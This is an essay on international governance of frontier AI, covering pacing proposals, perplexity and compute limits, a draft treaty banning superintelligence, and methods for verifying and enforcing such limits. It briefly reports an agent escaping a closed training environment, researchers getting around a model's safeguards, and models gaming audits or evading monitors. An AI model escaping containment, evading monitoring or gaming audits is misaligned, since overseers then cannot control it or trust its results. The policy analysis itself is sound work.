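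Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for an international body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United Nations would work on this with regional organizations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in writing the standards. This would answer the complaint that the United States and China would otherwise write the rules for everyone else, but it would also give many governments a say in decisions that may have to be made quickly.

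The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. They declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council.

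In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) think that offering countries civilian nuclear help in return for forgoing nuclear weapons partly explains why so few have them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries could have the bomb within a decade. About 40 countries are now able to build one, but only nine have. The offer was not the only reason, since some of the others rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Critics also worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons. Stafford and Trager still consider the offer important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons.

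In one model of an AI race, the leader shares some of its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Paying the laggard would be simpler, but it often fails. A laggard that receives one large payment can keep the money and continue racing. If the leader pays in installments, it has no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

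Sharing knowledge works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. The bargain can survive even if neither side can observe the other perfectly. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

Whether the bargain is possible depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. When the prize for winning is large and smaller advances are valuable too, a laggard that is far behind has no threat it can use to get a deal. Sometimes the gap can also be too small, presumably because a laggard with a good chance of winning would have to give up too much. This complicates American policy. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The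 controls may give American negotiators something to trade, but if they widen the gap too far, the United States loses its own reason to make such a deal.

The nuclear bargain also relies on a difference between civilian and military technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, so inspectors can distinguish a power program from a weapons program. In AI, a training method that improves a hospital's model may also improve a frontier model. The leader could avoid this problem by sharing access to its finished models and keeping the methods secret. But a laggard that relied on this access would lose the ability to resume the race, and in the theoretical model the leader keeps its promise because the laggard has that ability.

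The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons and concentrates inspections on other countries. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect the wrong places, because the most dangerous AI will probably come from the countries that lead the race. The agency would need access to the laboratories of its most powerful members, which need its help least and also have the most to hide.

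Even a well-designed standard doesn't remove the reward for being first, and laboratories may respond to it by racing harder, as they do in Gan's model. An agency that can delay a training run or a release can also slow development, and much of the debate in late 2026 was about such limits.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary. Their main fear was that AI would begin to speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or propose any rules.

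Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories included about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These are small minorities, but they include many of the people in charge of research.

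The modest request made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought it made the letter somewhat less honest. He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models breaking into other companies' systems, when many signatories were thinking of human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

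Other critics doubted the signatories' good faith. The Next Web quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying that the companies "could just stop". A company that stops alone may achieve little, but that doesn't excuse it from offering to slow down if its rivals do. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories answered that the effort should be international. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

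### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei went further and proposed limiting the pace of AI development through three steps that governments and companies could take in any order. Frontier AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and speed limits, and the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to terms whose compliance they could verify.

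The evaluators would have ongoing access like that of employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both how it trains its models and the finished products. This access is important for pacing because, as Fudenberg and Koh showed, a company can race in secret with unreleased models. Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

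In November, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would set minimum requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to exceed them in most areas, and that a company that fails to take reasonable care should be liable for the resulting harm even if it obeyed every safety law. An American law would cover most of the leading developers without a treaty, but it would not slow Chinese developers.

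*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more specific rule proposed by Amodei. A laboratory that trains a model more advanced than any before it would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

A short wait before a laboratory uses a new model in its research could matter. Suppose a laboratory needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it, to 60 days, then 30, then 15, and so on. The total never reaches 240 days, so on paper the laboratory could go through any number of generations in eight months. Real development would run into other limits long before that. But with a 30-day wait, a new model can no longer speed up the work on its successor within days, and people have at least a month to examine it before it is used.

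The wait therefore has little effect on a laboratory that builds one model a year and a large effect on one that builds a model every few weeks. The rule's weakness is that unused capability builds up, so a laboratory that abandons the rule can start using its newest model immediately.

### Limits based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI while people stay in control. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want every frontier laboratory to accept such limits so that careful ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026),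 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the next three words of a text are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per word, where "typical"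 means the geometric mean:

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

The model had a perplexity of 4, meaning it was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. Lower numbers are better on both scales, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no model may go below until people reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

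One advantage of perplexity over ordinary tests is that it has kept falling steadily as models improved, while many of those tests have become too easy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in reply to OpenAI's. But he has serious doubts about using loss as the basis for a limit.

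His main objection is that a cap on loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and successful actions, which can make it far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number.

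| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

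A cap on pretraining improvements could also give laboratories a reason to use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and that laboratories could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train. Companies are also difficult to compare, since each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

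In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider that last problem easy to solve, because a third party could test every company's models on the same text. They worry more about cheating. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give a probability of zero to any word containing it. A single such word in the test makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. Auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

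Larsen and colleagues also fear that researchers would keep finding more efficient methods while a cap was in force, and that a company could later use them to break the rule. If those methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds each year, after two years the company could get nine times as much out of the same chips. Someone might also steal the methods in the meantime. They therefore propose limiting research on pretraining methods as well as the training of new models.

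Even so, they support the cap because delay is useful even if some of it is lost later, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They doubt the cap would be enough, since it may already be possible to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through further training. Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. His measures cover more of the danger, but a rule based on three measures gives companies more to dispute.

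The proposal's biggest gap is political. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the idea as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that loosens only after a definite achievement can hold a company back for years. But until somebody specifies the numerical limit and the achievement that would loosen it, no laboratory would have to change what it does.

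### Red lines and bans

Two public appeals in 2025 asked governments to prohibit some AI development and uses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organizers presented at the UN General Assembly in September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission. In October, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

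A red line prohibits a use or a kind of behavior, so a developer may keep building stronger models as long as none of them crosses it. A government can support a red line on nuclear weapons without believing that superintelligence is possible. But red lines do little to slow a race, and a developer may not find out that its model can copy itself until after training it. The October statement would instead prohibit a level of capability, even for a careful developer. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a ban has to prohibit something that inspectors can recognize.

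In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article I would oblige each member not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and to avoid activities that materially advance toward it. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council and could add other powerful countries. A technical body would manage the restrictions and inspections. Further articles would set up a process for settling disputes, so that members would seldom need to take "Protective Actions" against a suspected violation.

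The draft uses the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute for how dangerous the model will be:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring, and only with approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they expect negotiators to revise it. People could keep using existing AI models, and the draft exempts specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

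Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. Someone with a permitted number of unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly soon, but could hardly train a prohibited model before it was obsolete.

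The most controversial part of the draft treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years, a set of chips that fits in a basement could take less than two months to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and the transformer alone saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty that limited chips but not research would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

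The draft would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or that would help people evade inspections. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science, but they think governments could keep the ban narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They compare the ban to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a better way to train AI is useful almost everywhere, unlike most discoveries in nuclear physics.

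Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, act to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect few countries to stay out once the two strongest powers agree, but a lasting ban still depends on how members treat those that do. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

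If everyone complied, the ban would remove the reward for winning the race, since nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence. But it would also make cheating more attractive, because a country that built superintelligence while the others complied would have no competitor. Much of the draft therefore concerns verification.

The ban is meant to end, though perhaps not for decades. Members could lift it once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years, experts agreed on the methods, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might help a lot, but they don't want to depend on it. They also reject the hope that AI could quickly solve alignment for us, because an early system might be too weak or too untrustworthy for the task. Amodei, by contrast, expects much from an extra year or two. The two sides disagree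 mainly about how hard alignment is, and a treaty reviewed every few years would let them settle part of the dispute with evidence.

States would also be more likely to comply with a temporary ban than a permanent one. If the conditions for lifting the ban were vague, it would look permanent to a state that wanted the technology.

Events since November 2025 have weakened the draft in one respect, because it controls the training of new models but mostly leaves people free to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would no longer be enough once AI could automate much of AI research, because governments would then have to control what existing models do. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was speeding up progress across the industry. Negotiators using the draft now would have to add rules for the use of existing models,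 which would require more intrusive inspections.

Limits on computation may also restrict fewer models than they appear to. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, well below outsiders' estimates. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed some of the most advanced models. The draft's limit is at least 100 times lower, so it would have stopped models well short of that scale, but it would also have prohibited many that have proved harmless.

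### A single international project

Some researchers want to end the race by having the competitors build advanced AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. Miles Brundage has suggested a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share the cost of experiments that none would pay for alone.

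If all members of a joint project receive the same results at the same time, none of them gains by hurrying. But the project must also have no outside rivals. In Armstrong's model, a team without rivals takes full precautions, while a team that leads a bitter enemy by a gap of 0.6 has a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. A joint project is therefore just another strong competitor in the race unless other projects are banned, and enforcing that ban would take nearly all the inspections that a prohibition would need.

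The members could also disagree. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could stop the project from using a discovery that both had paid for. If a majority decided, a country that lost an important vote might leave. Its scientists would take home everything they had learned, so the project would have spread the most dangerous knowledge to the states able to use it.

Competition has benefits that a monopoly would lack. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also exposes mistakes, as when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. A single project could hire people to attack its own systems, but their careers would depend on the institution they were criticizing.

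Supporters can reply that the race may end in a monopoly anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that if a private company builds an obedient superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might control it. A council of governments would be an improvement on that. But Scher and colleagues object to building superintelligence at all until someone knows how to align it, and an international team would not know this any better than a company does. They would allow a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions for ending the ban they propose. If the ban came first, the project would have an inspection system that already worked, and it could start without a rival close behind.

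### How each design would treat one training run

The table summarizes the designs in their international form. Most proposals leave some details open, so the entries describe what each design would need to work.

| What the design changes | Who is bound | Main rule | Who runs it | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors know | Frontier developers | Report research, oversight and use of computing power | Outside evaluators | Fear that rivals are secretly racing |
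| Standards | Developers of dangerous systems | Pass common tests and keep required safeguards | National agencies or an international one | Gain from skipping precautions |
| Speed | Frontier developers | Wait, or stay within a capability limit, until safeguards are ready | Governments, with evaluators inside companies | Gain from advancing faster than rivals |
| What anyone may build | All states, and through them companies and researchers | No large training runs and no research toward superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China, with a technical body | Hope of winning the prize |
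| Who builds | Member states and everyone in them | Only the joint project may develop advanced AI | The project's member governments | Rivalry between separate projects |

Suppose an American company is about to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, far more than it has used before. It expects the new model's perplexity to fall from 4 to 3. Its closest rival is three months behind. The company plans to use the model for its own research first and to sell it later.

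Under a transparency rule, a company could start a training run immediately, but its rivals would learn how much computing power it had committed. Rivals that had been holding back in the hope that the company would do the same would probably stop holding back, so an honest report could speed up the race in this case.

A standards agency would let a company train a model and would test it before release. If the standard applied only to products, the company could use an untested model in its own laboratory for months. To prevent this, the agency would have to require tests before internal use.

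The effect of a pacing rule would depend on what it measured. If the minimum perplexity were 3.5, the company could not complete the run as planned, but it could spend the same computing power on reinforcement learning for its current model. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that it could gain a lot by doing so. Under Amodei's waiting rule, it could train the new model but would have to wait before using it for AI research. A 60-day wait would use up two thirds of its lead if the rival ignored the rule, so the company would want the rule to apply to both.

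The draft treaty would prohibit the training run because it is 500 times over the treaty's limit. It would let the company keep selling its existing models but would bar its researchers from looking for a cheaper way to get the same result. A joint project would let its member governments decide whether to do the run. They might carry it out with the company's chips and some of its staff, but without a competitor three months behind, they could wait until they had finished their tests.

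If a company is in a country that hasn't joined the framework, reporting duties, standards and speed limits would affect it only if it wanted to sell to member countries or buy their chips. Under a ban or a joint project, members would refuse to sell it chips at all. If it already had enough chips, members would have to choose among sanctions, sabotage and letting the training run go ahead.

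## Verification, enforcement and exit

A limit on AI development gives each party a reason to cheat, so a state will accept one only if it expects to find out when a rival breaks it. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing a moderate danger hold back only if they can discover a rival's hidden progress soon enough.

A company can examine every part of its own model, but checking a rival's is harder. Trager (2025) explains in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that an outside verifier depends on signals from whoever controls the system. Trager thinks such checks could also stop competitors from trading every safety improvement for more performance, because each could confirm that the others were not doing so.

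### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could cover how much computing power each party has, what it uses that power for, what research its scientists do, and whether its developers take the safety measures they promised.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check because chips are physical objects, few factories can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling. Their use is harder to check because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors need records from inside the data center to tell these uses apart, and those records contain commercial and military secrets.

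Secret research is the hardest violation to find because it leaves the least evidence. A scientist may need only an idea and a few chips to test it. Safeguards can be hard to verify even when nobody hides anything. Inspectors can confirm that a company installed a safeguard, but they also have to judge whether it works. A company could open every file and still be unable to prove that nobody will ever get its model to help make a weapon.

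*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what each party declares and looking for what it leaves out. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in declared data centers but only 30 percent of secret sites, the lower rate matters more, because a cheater will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to discover.

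### Finding the chips

One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Governments could therefore register each new AI chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips even if an agreement has to cover ever smaller groups of them.

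Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has matched just 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

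Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to keep a register accurate. They designed these for American export controls but think they could also serve an international agreement. Auditors can trace a sample of chips through licenses, shipping records and warehouse logs, though this works poorly against sophisticated smugglers, who can forge documents. An authority can also select chips at random by serial number and give their owners a day or two to send them to a nearby office. This would disrupt data centers very little. In one group of about 1,000 chips, the operator already replaced faulty ones at a rate of about nine per 2,000 each year.

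A third method measures how far a chip is from a server at a known place. The server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to chip manufacturers' profits. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected, and a capable state might distort the results, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine it with inspections. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

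Governments would start by using satellite images to look for undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that these images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state deliberately hiding a site could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

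How much this matters depends on the limit. If each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site would need this long to reach two possible limits on training:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

Satellites would be a good first check on a limit of 10²⁶ operations. They would not be enough for the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a site too small to recognize from orbit could exceed it within a month. As better training methods forced negotiators to lower the limit, satellites would miss more of the sites that could exceed it.

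### Checking how data centers use their chips

Inspectors can visit a declared data center and compare the chips with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such visits possible with today's technology, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Operators can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included a staged inspection.

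Inspectors who have counted an operator's chips still need to know what the chips do, so the operator would declare each job it ran, along with the code and data. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and check whether the results nearly match. They would also have to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

A data center with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its operator declares 200,000 for training and 40,000 for serving customers, and power meters show that the chips ran at full capacity throughout, 60,000 chip-days remain unexplained. Real measurements would be less exact, and a method accurate to within 5 percent could miss 15,000 chip-days a month, equal to 500 chips working full time. That is a small part of a frontier training run but more than enough for many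 research experiments.

A developer would not hand its code and models to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest testing them in a sealed computing center that both sides have examined and that releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of what a group of chips has done, but it does not address undeclared chips.

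These verification tools are not ready. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that verification in data centers will be possible within a few years of serious effort, but describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that a treaty pausing training today would probably require shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make such a treaty harder to break and allow the data centers to reopen for permitted work.

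### Inspection and espionage

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no scientist had derived either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much it feared spies among the inspectors.

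Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, and thinks better monitoring could make it worse. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. The analytical tools that help inspectors find violations also help them infer other secrets. If a government restricts access for that reason, doubts about its compliance remain. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more afraid of exposing its secrets.

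Daley's main remedy is to let the inspected side confirm exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. He also wants both countries to test monitoring methods together before they take up negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, and AI negotiators would need results much sooner. Work could start without a treaty, and the Institute for Progress recommends that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, suggests that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on risks that cross borders.

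Inspections can't give states a reason to show restraint. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has little reason to let others see how far ahead it is.

### Evaluators, employees and spies

Outside evaluators working inside companies, as Amodei proposes, are the best available check on promised safety measures. The idea has a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But Wagman objects that evaluators solve the problem inside the laboratory but not between rival states. Beijing has no reason to believe an evaluator chosen by an American company, and Washington would hesitate to admit one chosen by Beijing. Evaluators also can't report on secret laboratories they don't know about.

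Employees might report violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 percent. With only 20 people, it is 18 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so even a large project might stay secret. Automation therefore threatens this method, because fewer people will know enough to report anything as AI takes over the work of engineers.

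Governments can protect and reward people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It could also entitle inspectors to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could have spies, interviews and whistleblower programs in place within a year.

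Governments can use spies and intercepted communications without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that reveals its evidence may expose its source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to trust it. The false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 show how dangerous that trust can be. Countries with weak intelligence services would depend on countries with stronger ones, although the United States and China would each have good reason to watch the other.

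### Restrictions on research

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, later examined how governments could check its ban on research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

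Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would want to test its discoveries on a large group of chips. Most such groups would be monitored, and Scher recommends that inspectors review the training runs on them for new methods that matter to frontier AI. An automated review could do this without showing the code to a person. Review would not stop a state that both developed and used its methods in secret, but it would keep illegal discoveries out of the largest data centers.

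The ban would also deter people from doing or funding the work, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher expects that criminalizing the work would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, researchers working at 10 percent of that level would need ten years to make the progress they now make in one. A ban could therefore slow progress considerably even if inspectors missed many violations.

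Automation weakens this argument. A secret project currently needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, the project will need only chips, and scaring human scientists away will no longer slow it much. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centers the most difficult challenge. Of the 28 measures he examines, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and automated reviews of code and AI use to work best for declared organizations.

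Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression. This risk is small for whistleblower programs and much larger for lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. Lie detectors are also unproven as a way to screen people.

### Discovering a violation in time

If a state starts a secret project and the other parties have an independent 20 percent chance of discovering it each month, they have a 74 percent chance of discovering it within six months (1 − 0.8⁶).

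The parties have to discover a prohibited project early enough to agree on a response and carry it out before the project succeeds. Daley says that finding a prohibited training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If the project would succeed after six months and the response takes two, they have to discover it within four.

| Time needed to respond | 20% chance of discovery each month | 10% chance each month |
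|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 47% |
| 2 months | 59% | 34% |
| 4 months | 36% | 19% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

Responding faster can help as much as watching more closely. When the monthly chance of discovery is 20 percent, cutting the response time from four months to two raises the chance of stopping the project from 36 to 59 percent. To match that with a four-month response, the parties would have to raise their monthly chance of discovery to 36 percent. It would probably be easier to speed up the response by agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what follows.

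These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chance of discovery each month is independent, when a project that goes unnoticed in January may also be more likely to go unnoticed in June. If half of all projects had a 40 percent chance of discovery each month and the other half had none, the average would still be 20 percent, but the chance of finding a project within six months would fall from 74 to 48 percent. Using several unrelated methods helps, since a whistleblower may report a site that satellites miss.

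### Enforcement

A response to a violation has to stop the project or deter states from cheating in the first place. Suppose a successful secret project would be worth 100 to the state that runs it. If other states have a 59 percent chance of stopping it in time, the state can expect to lose by cheating when the penalty for being caught exceeds 69 on the same scale. If their chance is only 36 percent, the penalty has to exceed 178. Slow responses therefore require harsher threats, which other governments may be unwilling to carry out.

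The parties could stop selling chips to the violator, along with the machines and parts needed to make them. This would hurt a state that planned to expand but do little against a project that already had enough chips to finish. The threat is also weaker if the restriction is already in place. The United States already limits chip sales to China, so it would have to sell more in return for compliance before it could threaten to stop.

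Sanctions on other trade have a broader effect, but they work slowly and also harm the countries that impose them. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions earlier, to win a mutual agreement. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but if the terms still favored the United States, China would have a strong reason to cheat later.

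If one party breaks the agreement, the others could also respond by resuming their own development. This needs no court or international army, and the threat is credible because they had wanted the technology too. It works only if they can still catch up. It also restarts the race that the agreement was meant to slow, so it works better as a threat than as a remedy. They could limit the damage by going only as far as the violator had and stopping when the violator did.

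Engineers might eventually build enforcement into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working unless several governments renew a license. This could stop a project within days, but it would also let a hostile government interfere with hospitals and banks that relied on those chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

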